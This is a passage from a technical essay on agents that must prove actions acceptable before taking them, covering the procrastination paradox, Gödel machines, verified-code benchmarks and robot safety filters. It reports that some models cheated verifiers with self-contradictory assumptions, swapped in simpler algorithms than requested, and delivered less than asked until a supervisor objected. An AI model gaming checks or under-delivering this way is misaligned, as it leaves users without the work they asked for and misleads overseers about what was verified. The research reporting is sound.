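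A more promising repair uses an endless sequence of sound theories in which each one trusts the next, so the agent never runs out of theories. The trust covers only statements that something holds for every time t, where a computer can check each case. This includes "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t", but not "someone will eventually press the button", which no finite amount of waiting can refute. The trust therefore extends more readily to avoiding harm than to achieving something at an unspecified time. Fallenstein and Soares also extend it to comparisons of value by discounting, which means giving later rewards smaller weights with a finite total.

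Löb's theorem does not apply to the expected-utility agents that Demski and colleagues study. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because such an agent hardly reasons about a separate later self.

### When refusal leads to action

Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At every step it can press the button or leave it alone, and leaving it alone returns the agent to the same situation. Fallenstein and Soares make pressing the fallback. Pressing has an expected utility of 1, and the expected utility of leaving the button alone depends entirely on what the agent does later.

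An agent that trusts its own proofs can reason that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Either way the goal is achieved, so waiting is as good as pressing. A tie satisfies the target theorem, so the agent waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

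An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot complete the argument for waiting, because it does not trust its own later proofs. The verifier rejects the proposal to wait, so the agent falls back on pressing the button. The Löbian obstacle, which stopped the earlier agent from installing a good successor, here makes the agent do the right thing at once. The proof test is therefore biased toward the fallback, and the designers decide whether the fallback is inaction. If the fallback were to leave the button alone, pressing would still be easy to justify, since 1 is the highest possible utility, but the agent would press only if its suggester proposed it.

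The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the paradox also arises for agents that reason with probabilities instead of formal proofs. In an endless line of agents, each succeeds if it or any later agent presses the button. The agents consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle must assign probability 1 to a press at some point, but this is consistent with no agent ever pressing the button.

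A commenter on the post objects that agents could hardly keep passing the task on forever in real life. If there is a last agent, it has to press the button, which gives the circular argument a starting point. Discounting would probably help too, although a reply points out that it would rate a wonderful civilisation that lasted long enough and then died almost as highly as one that lasted for ever. The objection is fair for endless delay, but with a deadline, self-trusting agents may all wait until the last moment, which is harmless only if nothing can break in the meantime. The fallback also affects behaviour when time is finite. Even an agent with a single day will press the button immediately if pressing is its fallback and it cannot justify waiting.

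### A fallback that keeps searching

Before Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself, it must prove that the change is better than continuing as it is, which includes continuing to search for proofs. Fallenstein and Soares explain why this is so hard to prove. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could later prove anything, including that it should switch to whatever new program the suggester happened to offer, and that program might be the best possible one. The machine therefore cannot rule out that continuing is optimal, so it cannot prove that any change is strictly better.

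This is the seedling problem in an extreme form, because the upper limit on x is now close to the best value any policy could reach. Suppose a machine has 100 steps left and can earn at most 1 per step. Continuing would earn 10, but the machine can prove only that it would earn at most 99, because it earns nothing in the current step while it searches. It therefore rejects a rewrite that would earn 0.9 per step, or 90 in total, but accepts one that would earn 100 by pressing a lever for the full reward at every step. Fallenstein and Soares's argument thus has an exception for a change that beats the most the machine could earn after a delay.

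A commenter in the online discussion *AI reflection problem* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, expecting that the machine's first change will probably look like an immediate jump to optimality. Such a bias would favor large steps over small ones. Where a lever gives the maximum reward, the machine makes that jump without ever upgrading its proof system. In more complicated settings, the commenter found no convincing reason for the search ever to end.

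Schmidhuber is more optimistic about small steps, and thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the negligible time the change takes. If the faster machine will run the same searches and accept the same programs, only sooner, then its unknown future and the effect of any inconsistency are nearly the same with or without the change. They would then mostly cancel in the comparison, which could make the proof possible. But it is difficult to prove that the two futures stay this similar, because in a changing world a search that ends earlier may use different observations and settle on a different program.

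A commenter in the same discussion proposes a simpler design with two programs. The first acts in the world, and at the start it "just sits still and does nothing". The second, which cannot change itself, searches for proofs that some other acting program has higher expected utility. Whenever it finds such a proof, it replaces the first program with the better one. Standing still is easy to analyse in many environments, so the first replacement should come quickly. After that, any further replacement must be proved better than the new program. If the new program's expected utility is hard to determine, later replacements will have to resemble it. The commenter admits that the design ignores the danger that the acting program might damage the hardware running the proof search.

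### Testing changes instead of proving them

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they considered it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial. Even a testing tool, which seems sure to help a coding agent, may confuse the agent in a set-up the tool wasn't designed for. Their system starts with a single coding agent built around a language model that stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from a growing archive edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark. Changes such as viewing files by line and making several attempts at a task are modest, but their value depends on a language model for which nobody has useful axioms.

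The experiment does not isolate the effect of requiring proofs, because Zhang and colleagues also relaxed a second condition. A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. On the path to the best SWE-bench agent, the versions from rounds 4 and 56 both scored below their parents. A rule that each version must score at least as well as its parent would have discarded them. Schmidhuber's target theorem could in principle allow such a dip, since it counts later gains, but the machine would have to prove those gains in advance. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to Zhang and colleagues' system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates later gains by measurement, guiding its search with a measure defined over a version's whole line of descent.

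Testing also lacks the guarantee that the fallback provided. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes selected for benchmark scores might introduce vulnerabilities the benchmark does not measure. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behaviour.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the comparison with the current version but replaces the proof with a statistical test. The test limits the probability that the system will ever accept a change that is not an improvement. Shared unknowns cancel here too, because the old and new versions are tested on the same examples. In one run, two versions of an image classifier each labelled 25,000 randomly drawn images. Both were right or both were wrong on 20,105 images, which therefore did not affect the decision. Only the new version was right on 3,941 and only the old one on 954,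 so the system adopted the new version. For a second candidate, only the candidate was right on 401 images and only the current version on 405, so the system kept the current version.

Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of always refusing changes, using a simulation in which a system repeatedly adjusted a setting for approximating integrals. A policy of rejecting every change made no mistakes but ended with only 47.2% of the tasks solved, against 77.7% with the statistical test. A quick check on eight examples did almost as well, at 75.8%, but in 76.5% of its runs it accepted at least one change that was no improvement. The statistical test needed about nine times as many comparisons as the quick check. When the tasks demanded higher precision, the quick check made no such mistakes and reached the same final score as the statistical test.

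A statistical test is biased toward large improvements. With a standard test of the kind Wu and colleagues analyse, halving the true gain roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. The total allowance for error also has to cover every attempt, so later candidates must pass a stricter test. In one simulated setting, a candidate with a real gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of acceptance at the usual 5% error level, but only 4.6% at the level reserved for the tenth attempt. A proof test doesn't have this difficulty with small gains. The lamp in the greenhouse passes with a gain of 1 and would also pass with a gain of 0.001.

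### Requiring agreement with the old version

Amin describes a system in which resemblance to the fallback must be proved, whereas in the greenhouse example it was a side effect of ignorance. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and those programs can change its rules. A change takes effect only with a proof, checked in Lean, that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one. According to the notes to namin's *lean-emerald*, a compact rebuild of the interpreter, this means that every call that already succeeded must still give the same result.

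In the original language, a program cannot apply a number as if it were a function, so the expression (2 3 4) has no value. Amin's example of an acceptable change treats applying a number as multiplication, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. A second change would double every numeric result. It has no valid proof, because (+ 1 2) would become 6, so the interpreter rejects it. When the check is switched off in *lean-emerald*, both changes go through, and (2 3 4) gives 48.

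The rule does not depend on whether a change is an improvement. If the original interpreter had a fault that made (+ 1 2) equal 4, a proposal to correct it would fail for the same reason as the doubling. The rule is very permissive where the old interpreter gave no result. Multiplication is a sensible meaning for (2 3 4), but a change that always returned 7 in such cases would also satisfy the rule. Replacing an error with a result can still have consequences, for instance if another program relied on the error to detect bad input, but the rule does not protect errors.

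## Evidence from programs that must come with proofs

Language models already write programs that must come with proofs. In the task that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call vericoding in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, a model receives a formal specification of what a program must do, then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A verifier accepts or rejects the pair. Here the model is the suggester, the program is the action, and the target theorem is that the program meets its specification. The fallback is to deliver no program.

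Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, which differ in speed, memory use and how hard they are to prove correct, so the model's choice among them can reveal a bias. Bursuc and colleagues let the model change its program between attempts to make the proof easier. Their system stops at the first program that passes verification, so it is an example of acting on the first proof found.

Vericoding is only partly comparable to acting in the physical world. The definition of a programming language specifies what every instruction computes, whereas the hospital robot had no axioms about pedestrians. Missing axioms therefore rarely prevent a proof that a program's output is correct, so vericoding mostly provides evidence about proofs that are too long or too hard to find.

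### Correct programs that run too slowly

In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) translated 250 programming competition problems into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Their agent received each problem in English along with a formal specification, and had up to 20 attempts to write a program that Dafny would verify. The researchers then compiled the verified easy and medium solutions to Python and ran the original competition tests, which limit time and memory.

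| Difficulty | Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

More than half of the verified easy solutions and almost nine in ten of the verified medium ones failed, but none failed because of a wrong answer.

Breen and colleagues name two causes. The specifications generally constrain the result but not the time or memory used, so the agent can choose an inefficient method that is easier to verify. The compiled code is also slow whatever the method, because Dafny's versions of structures such as sets and maps can be slower than the native ones in Python or C++. Breen and colleagues replaced some of these structures with faster ones, which reduced this second slowdown but did not eliminate it.

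A small example illustrates the first cause. Suppose a program must decide whether any two numbers in a list add up to 100. A program that checks every pair almost restates the specification, so its proof is short. A faster program sorts the list and moves two markers inward from the ends, but its proof must show that the markers never skip a pair that adds up to 100. For a list of 100,000 numbers, the first program may make about five billion comparisons, while the second needs about 100,000 steps after sorting.

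The counts in the table do not separate the two causes. One way to separate them would be to write a known fast solution to each problem in Dafny and compile it the same way. If that solution passed, the agent's choice of method would be the cause of the timeout, and if it also timed out, the cause would be the compiled code. Without this test, the 83 timeouts are only an upper limit on how many happened because the agent chose a slow method.

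### Simpler algorithms than the ones requested

In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write and verify 77 classical algorithms. Bubble sort, which is simple and slow, and merge sort, which is faster, can both satisfy the same specification for sorting. Zhao and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each verified program used the algorithm described in the prompt.

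Google's Gemini-3 Flash produced verified Dafny programs for 43 tasks (55.84%), but only 31 (40.26%) remained after this check. The 12 rejected programs include cheating as well as simplification. Some models added a self-contradictory assumption, which lets a verifier prove anything. Others verified a simpler version of the requested algorithm, such as union-find without path compression.

Union-find tracks which items belong to the same group. Each item points to another item in its group, and the chain of pointers ends at one item that represents the group. To find an item's group, the program follows the chain to its end. With path compression, it then points every item it passed directly to the representative, which makes later searches much shorter. A version without path compression gives the same answers and is easier to prove correct, because its searches don't change any pointers,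 so there is no need to prove that such changes keep every item in its group.

The size of the drop varied widely between models and languages. In Lean, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 18 programs to 9, while Gemini-3 Flash fell only from 7 to 6. These figures show that simplification happens, but they give a poor estimate of how often because there are so few programs and cheating is mixed in.

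Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect in *Vero*. They gave four coding agents 43 software projects in Lean, each with many specifications to prove. In one condition, the agents had to prove that the code they were given met the specifications. In the other, they could write their own code for the same specifications.

One project solves the assignment problem, which is to match workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The supplied 409-line program used the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but keeps complicated records as it runs. Three of the four agents replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every possible matching and keeps the cheapest. There are about 3.6 million matchings for 10 workers and about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20, so the replacement is too slow to be useful in practice. But it is much easier to prove correct, because the cheapest of all the matchings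 is by definition the best one. With the supplied code, every agent proved 12 of the 19 specifications and failed on the seven about finding the best matching. The three agents that replaced the code proved all 19 for their own versions.

Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent completed a project by substituting a different algorithm. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 for the supplied code. The paper's description of this as giving up efficiency for provability fits only the three cases above. In the other two, the agents replaced a hand-written routine with merge sort from Lean's standard library, which comes with proofs about its results. In a project on linked lists, this raised the number of proved specifications from 81 to 109, and a library merge sort is a perfectly good choice. The preference for familiar actions that reusable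 lemmas create may therefore have no drawback.

Letting agents write their own code did not help overall. The four agents each attempted all 43 projects, both with supplied code and with the freedom to write their own, for 172 attempts in each condition. In 13 cases an agent completed a project only when it could write its own code, and in 17 cases only with the supplied code. Writing the code added work, and agents sometimes left part of a program unfinished, so the project would not build and none of its proofs counted.

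The agents also rarely went back to their code when a proof stalled. The typical amount of code stopped growing within the first half of a run, while the proofs kept growing until the deadline. One agent tried in 16 separate files to prove that its own function agreed with a reference function, but never copied the reference definition, which would have made the proof trivial. So these agents did not search systematically for the most provable program. Where they favoured provable code, they mostly did so from the first draft.

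### What makes a program easy to prove

*Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) measured how much a program's form affects its chance of being verified. For each of 73 tasks, the paper's system, Diversify2Verify, wrote four programs, two using arrays and two using linked lists. In each pair, one program used loops and the other used recursion, in which a function calls itself on a smaller part of the problem. Each program had to pass example tests before the system tried to verify it.

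The four forms lead to different proofs. A proof about a loop over an array needs statements about everything the loop has already processed, and must show that each index stays within the array. A recursive function on a list follows the structure of the list, and its proof can often do the same, but it may need extra lemmas about membership or length.

Of the 292 programs, 96 verified at first and 154 had verified after two rounds of repair. At least one form verified for 49 tasks, while the most successful single form verified for 44. Those 49 tasks account for 196 programs, of which 42 failed, so about one version in five could not be verified within two rounds of repair even though another version of the same solution could. The comparison is slightly inexact because Yu and Martins wrote separate specifications for arrays and lists and did not prove them equivalent.

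These results show that programs meant to do the same job can fare differently on a proof test, but not that one form always does better. In the paper's running example, both array versions verified immediately and both list versions needed two repairs, but the task was about positions in arrays.

*TrustedCode* by Danial and Khan (2026), a small study of ten Python programs, found changes in opposite directions. When the model could not prove that a recursive factorial function would stop, it went back to a simple loop. But when it repeatedly failed to verify a loop that added up an array, it succeeded with a simple recursive function. Which program is easier to prove therefore depends on the task, the verifier and the available lemmas, and it may not be the shorter or more natural one.

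### Proving a method or checking each result

A designer can demand one proof that a method always works, or a separate proof that each result is acceptable. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, compared the two for a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The same coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, wrote three compiler optimisations in both ways. For full verification, the agent had to prove that the optimisation preserves the behaviour of every program. For credible compilation, the optimisation produced a certificate each time it ran that the new program behaved like the old one, and a verified checker accepted or rejected the certificate. The agent proved nothing about the optimisation itself in this case.

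One optimisation removes code that can never run. In the version without a general proof, the agent used a search that takes time proportional to the number of instructions, N. In the fully verified version, it used repeated sweeps through the whole program, which take time proportional to N². It also chose lists over faster data structures. Rinard attributes these choices to ease of proof, and the agent itself gave this reason for some of its restrictions. Under supervision, the agent later replaced a similar sweeping method in another optimisation. The change made that analysis 35 to 393 times faster and required new proofs.

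Full verification used 9 to 25 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model generates), not counting the work on the shared checker. The finished optimisations were also slower. On the benchmark program that took longest to compile, one verified optimisation took about 165 times as long as its unproved counterpart, or nearly ten times as long when the counterpart's time included checking certificates. On some small programs the verified version was faster, because checking the certificate took longer than the whole verified optimisation.

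The agent also did less than Rinard had asked. At first it replaced unreachable instructions with halt instructions instead of removing them, so that no jump would need a new destination. It replaced useless assignments with instructions that do nothing, and handled only three of nine kinds of assignment. The agent dropped most of these restrictions only after the supervisor objected.

This is a real case of a proof requirement favouring low-impact actions. The theorem is that the optimised program behaves like the original, so the original serves as the fallback, and leaving it unchanged is the easiest proposal to justify. Changes that keep its layout are the next easiest, much as the greenhouse agent could justify proposals that left most of the seedlings alone. This effect depends heavily on the theorem. In the assignment problem, the specification described a result instead of a comparison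 with existing code, and the easiest program to verify would use enormous amounts of computing time.

A proof about a single action, as in Fallenstein and Soares's design, resembles a certificate, because the suggester can find the action by any fast, unproved method. Rinard's results therefore suggest that the bias toward slow but provable methods will be weaker for single actions than for actions that install a program or successor meant to handle every future input. The evidence covers only three optimisations and one supervisor. Both versions also had to pass a formal check, so the experiment compares two places to require a proof and provides little evidence about the effect of having no proof requirement.

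### Weakening the claim

A model can also make a proof easier by proving less about the same program. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verified but Vacuous* by reproducing an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 small programming problems in HumanEval.

Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition (a statement of what the program's output must satisfy). Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a property defined in a separate specification. For most of the others, Dafny established little more than that the program was well formed and would stop.

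Much of this result may come from the prompt, whose example had no postcondition and listed expected outputs that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model copied this format. The 1.9% figure also understates the number of meaningful claims, because a postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" can be useful without referring to a separately defined property. Vempaty and colleagues make both points. The experiment shows that an acceptance rate can mean little, but not that the model dropped the postconditions to avoid proving them.

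Danial and Khan report something closer to deliberate weakening. Their model had to write both the specifications and the proofs, and when it could not prove complex postconditions, it fell back on the simplest specification available. This describes how one model behaved on ten programs, which are too few to estimate a rate.

Proving a weaker claim is different from choosing a simpler program. Union-find without path compression still answers every query correctly, and the user loses only speed, but a program with no postcondition might give any answer. The difference matters for the proposed agents because an agent with a fixed target theorem cannot weaken its claim this way but can still choose a simpler action.

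A fixed theorem may be too weak. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their collection that trivial programs could satisfy. Vempaty and colleagues built a second system that accepts a program only if its postcondition refers to the separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely reason, but faults in translation or in the tests could also contribute.

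### The reply that speed was missing from the specification

The slow programs met their specifications, which did not mention speed. One could therefore object that the slowness is the fault of whoever wrote the specifications, not evidence of bias, and that adding a time limit would fix it.

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026), which presents a language in which programmers write only specifications, supports part of this reply. Each specification must determine the program's output completely but leaves speed open. Henniger, Chong and Amin gave the same three specifications to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. One was for a compression program whose output must be as short as the format allows, so both models' programs had to compress equally well. But even after a round of optimisation, Claude's program compressed four megabytes of text in 0.63 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took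 25.6 seconds. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the times were 0.13 and 47.8 seconds.

To get the optimised programs, Henniger and colleagues asked each model, after its first success, to make its program faster while meeting the same proof obligations. They accepted a change only if the proofs still passed and the program ran faster. The request helped GPT-6 Astra greatly on Sudoku, where its first program had not finished the hard puzzles within 900 seconds. The models could evidently meet the proof obligations with faster programs than the ones they first submitted.

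The faster programs needed longer proofs in all six cases. Claude's first version of an interpreter took 76.9 seconds on a standard task and needed 655 lines of proof. The optimised version took 18.5 seconds and needed 2,564 lines. Some of the extra proof reflects longer code, but a model that stops at its first verified program avoids writing any of it. Henniger and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models largely to how ambitious each was about speed, and they did not test either model without the proof requirement.

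An incomplete specification explains why the verifier accepts a slow program, but not why the model writes one. Programmers also work from descriptions that omit a time limit, yet they usually avoid trying every possible matching of workers to jobs. Zhao and colleagues' prompts described the intended algorithm, and Breen and colleagues' agent could read the original competition problem. Such problems normally state the maximum input size, and experienced competitors use it to infer how fast the program must run. The models thus had informal information about the intended method or speed, but only the formal requirements determined whether they succeeded.

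If a specification includes speed, speed must also be proved, and recent work shows that such proofs are possible. *CrossCheck I* (2026) provides machine-checked upper bounds on the resources programs use, along with a verified checker for such bounds. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), language models propose evolutionary algorithms, which search by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions, and prove bounds on their running time in Lean. Henniger and colleagues also plan to let programmers specify limits on running time.

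Requiring a bound also creates a bias toward programs whose running time is easy to bound. *CrossCheck I* covers loops but not recursion, and its bounds must be affine, meaning a constant plus a fixed amount for each unit of the input parameters. The usual form of merge sort is recursive and its running time grows slightly faster than an affine bound allows, so the method can't handle it, even though it is an excellent way to sort. Converting the bounds from units of cost to seconds also requires an assumption about the machine.

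Better proof methods could extend the range, but some good algorithms really do have bad worst cases. The simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under linear constraints, is usually very fast, but on specially constructed problems the running time of its common versions grows exponentially with problem size. The ellipsoid method has a much better worst-case guarantee but is much slower in practice. A specification that requires such a guarantee would therefore rule out the common versions of the simplex method and allow the ellipsoid method. In the notation used earlier, the simplex method has a high value and a low provable lower bound. A requirement about average time would better reflect its usual speed, but would need axioms about which problems will come up.

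A specification that covers speed can still omit other properties. GPT-6 Astra's first compression program was verified, yet it crashed after about a tenth of a second because it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. Dafny's proof had treated this memory as unlimited. A verified program can also leak a secret key through small differences in its running time, a risk that Henniger and colleagues leave out of scope. The reply is right that adding to the specification can fix any particular omission, but it gives no way to be sure that none remain.

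A designer can require a particular algorithm instead of adding a time limit. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) had Claude turn published algorithms into precise step-by-step descriptions and write a specification for each. A person reviewed both, and software then locked them. After that, the agent could add only material that served the proof and had no effect when the program ran, so it could not swap in an easier algorithm.

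The agent still verified difficult algorithms this way, including Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which finds the largest possible set of pairs in a network, and the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the points in a program that every route to a given place must pass through. Many of the proofs took a few hours to a few days, with a person supervising and sometimes suggesting a change of strategy. The models' preference for simpler algorithms therefore does not show that efficient ones cannot be proved correct. But locking the algorithm works only when somebody already knows which algorithm is best, so it does not help an agent whose suggester is supposed to find better actions than its designers can think of.

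### The comparison that is still missing

The strength of the bias depends on how much harder it is to prove a good program correct than to write one. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that as a model made more attempts, the share of problems for which it had written a program that passed the tests rose quickly toward 100%, while the share with a successful proof rose much more slowly. A model in this position can prove correct only some of the many programs that appear to work, so a proof requirement could strongly affect which one it chooses.

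Proving programs correct may be getting easier for agents. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents have now proved every theorem in VeriContest, a collection of competition problems in Rust. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. If proofs become this easy everywhere, an agent could write the best program it knows and prove it afterwards, so it would have little reason to settle for a simpler one. The paper leaves open how well the result will carry over to commercial code with newly written specifications.

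None of these experiments measures the bias itself, which would require giving the same model the same tasks with and without a proof requirement and comparing the correct programs. Ye and colleagues vary whether the code is fixed, and Rinard varies what the proof is about. Vempaty and colleagues compare programs with and without postconditions. On HumanEval, 80.2% of programs with a postcondition passed the tests, against 94.2% of programs without one. But the model decided when to write a postcondition, and it may have done so more often on harder problems. Vempaty and colleagues therefore draw no causal conclusion, and ask for an experiment with comparable tasks, the same model and information, equal budgets for attempts and repairs, and a full count of failures.

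To test for bias, the two groups should also write in the same language and use the same compiler. Otherwise slowness caused by the language or compiler could be mistaken for a slow choice of algorithm, as it may be in Breen and colleagues' results. Half of each group should receive an explicit request for speed. If the verified programs were slower only without that request, the reply about incomplete specifications would be largely right. If they were slower even with it, the proof requirement itself would be slowing them down. The experimenters should compare speeds on tasks that both groups solved, and report separately the tasks that only the group without proofs could solve, because the requirement also does harm when it rules out good programs that never get a proof.

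## Evidence from robots and learning agents behind safety filters

Robotics researchers often make the comparison that is missing for verified programs. They train the same learning agent twice, once without a safety filter and once with a filter that checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a failure. Some filters rely on proofs and others on learned estimates, so the results help separate the effect of requiring proof from the effect of knowing too little about the world.

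### What a safety filter checks

The suggester in this work is usually a policy that learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The designers specify a set of failure states, such as those in which the robot touches a wall. The filter must also keep the agent out of states from which it can no longer avoid failure, such as a car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h. It therefore relies on a safe set, which contains no failure states and which the agent can always stay inside with suitable actions. The filter passes a proposed action if every possible result lies in the safe set, and otherwise substitutes another action.

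*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes several possible substitutes for an action that the safety filter rejects: a fixed action such as braking or doing nothing, the least risky action available, or the permitted action that the agent rates highest. If braking is the only substitute, every rejection slows the robot down, whereas substituting the highest-rated permitted action keeps it working on its task. The paper calls the filter a shield, a term that usually refers to filters computed from a finite model of the environment. Many shields accept a small risk of failure, such as 1%.

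A filter's target theorem is a safety statement, like the travel agency's contract. The filter does not test whether an action is beneficial, so a robot that drives in circles all day can pass. Because the filter never compares the values of actions, the agent can choose among the permitted ones using estimates learned from experience that it cannot prove. A filter would let the chess player from the earlier example choose the promising attack over the forced draw, unless the designers counted losing as a failure. A filter can therefore favour predictable actions only when the prediction is about safety.

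### A cautious model makes a cautious car

Suppose a car has 25 metres of clear road ahead. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so the highest speed from which it can stop within distance d satisfies:

v² = 2bd

If the brakes deliver 8 m/s² but the filter's model guarantees only 4 m/s², the filter limits speed to about 14 m/s, even though speeds up to 20 m/s are safe. A larger proof budget would not raise the limit, because the higher limit does not follow from the model's axioms, but a brake test could justify an axiom that guarantees stronger braking. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds this kind of learning into the shield. A person writes a model with unknown parameters, and software turns it into a shield and a list of statements that, if proved, establish that the shield is sound. While the agent runs, the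 shield estimates the parameters from observations, with a total allowed chance of error that is typically as small as one in a million.

A limited view has the same effect as weak brakes. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), a robot discovers its surroundings as it moves, and the shield has to assume that everything outside its view is unsafe. The robot must therefore always be able to stay within the area it can see. The shields in the experiments had a safety rate of 100%, but the same rule would limit a car's speed in fog, because the car would have to be able to stop within the distance it could see. With brakes of 8 m/s², it could drive at up to 20 m/s with 25 metres of visibility and up to 40 m/s with 100 metres.

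The car slows down because its model supports a proof that it will stop from low speeds but not from higher ones. The same caution would make an aeroplane fly faster if the filter's estimate of the stalling speed were uncertain, because an aeroplane stalls when it flies too slowly.

### Robots that froze in crowds

Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

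Growing uncertainty about where people will move seems to explain this. Suppose two people stand side by side in a corridor six metres wide, evenly spaced, and each might walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s. After one second, each could be anywhere in a circle three metres across. The two circles span the corridor, so a robot that must avoid every place a person might be has no way past. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion" and counts it among the causes of freezing. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes worst-case reasoning as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds.

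However, Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty about the predictions contributed little to the problem. If a row of people walks shoulder to shoulder toward the robot, it finds no gap even when it can predict exactly where each of them would go if it weren't there. In reality the people would move aside a little as the robot approached, but a planner that predicts each person separately from the robot, as the hospital robot's did at the ward door, cannot represent this.

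The first remedy was therefore to model cooperation. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman and others tested a planner that predicts the paths of the robot and the pedestrians jointly. At densities near one person per square metre, it performed about as well as people who steered the robot by remote control. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the joint planner. A simpler planner, of a kind common in robotic tour guides, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

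Several later planners try to avoid situations where the robot would freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will go, marks out zones where the robot could get stuck or obstruct people, and steers it around those zones. This reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) combines a general assumption of cooperation with a search for gaps in the crowd, which usually makes the path slightly longer. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes other robots that speak to people or touch them to clear the way.

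Other planners set their safety margins according to how wrong their recent predictions were. In one test in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), a person walked around the robot and then stood still behind it. The area of uncertainty around the person's predicted path shrank almost to nothing within about three seconds. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses margins of this kind in two stages. The planner first treats the margins as preferences, so it always finds some plan. It then executes the plan only if a separate check certifies both the plan and an emergency manoeuvre against the margins. These two stages resemble the division of work between suggester and verifier, with measured error bounds in place of axioms.

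The assumptions these planners make about people may be wrong. A pedestrian looking at a phone may not step aside, and someone who has stood still for three seconds can start walking. Worst-case reasoning assumes only a limit on how fast people move, but in a dense crowd it may not allow the robot to move at all.

### When filtering costs nothing

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a good enough filter doesn't remove any options that a safe agent would use. This contradicts the common assumption that a filter must reduce an agent's performance because it removes options.

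Their theorem starts from the largest possible safe set. In each state s of this set, let A_safe(s) contain the actions whose possible results all lie in the set. A perfect filter, φ, turns each proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) with two properties:

1. φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever the policy proposes.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

The first property makes the filter safe, and the second makes it as permissive as a safe filter can be. The theorem also assumes that such a filter exists, every training run starts inside the safe set, rewards are bounded, later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and the environment, rewards and filter don't change over time. It has some technical conditions too, such as the safe set being closed and not empty.

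Under these assumptions, the agent never fails, even during training. A learning method that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges behind the filter. If the agent finds a policy whose value is within some small amount ε of the best possible value behind the filter, the actions it executes achieve a value within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

The proof works because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows. Then:

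the maximum of Q(s, φ(s, a)) over all actions a = the maximum of Q(s, a) over the actions in A_safe(s)

For the car with good brakes, the filter changes a proposal of 25 m/s to some speed of at most 20 m/s and leaves a proposal of 20 m/s unchanged. An agent that may propose any speed can therefore achieve exactly what an agent that proposes only safe speeds can. The same holds in every state, so the best value behind the filter and the best value among safe policies satisfy the same recursive equation. Because of discounting, that equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

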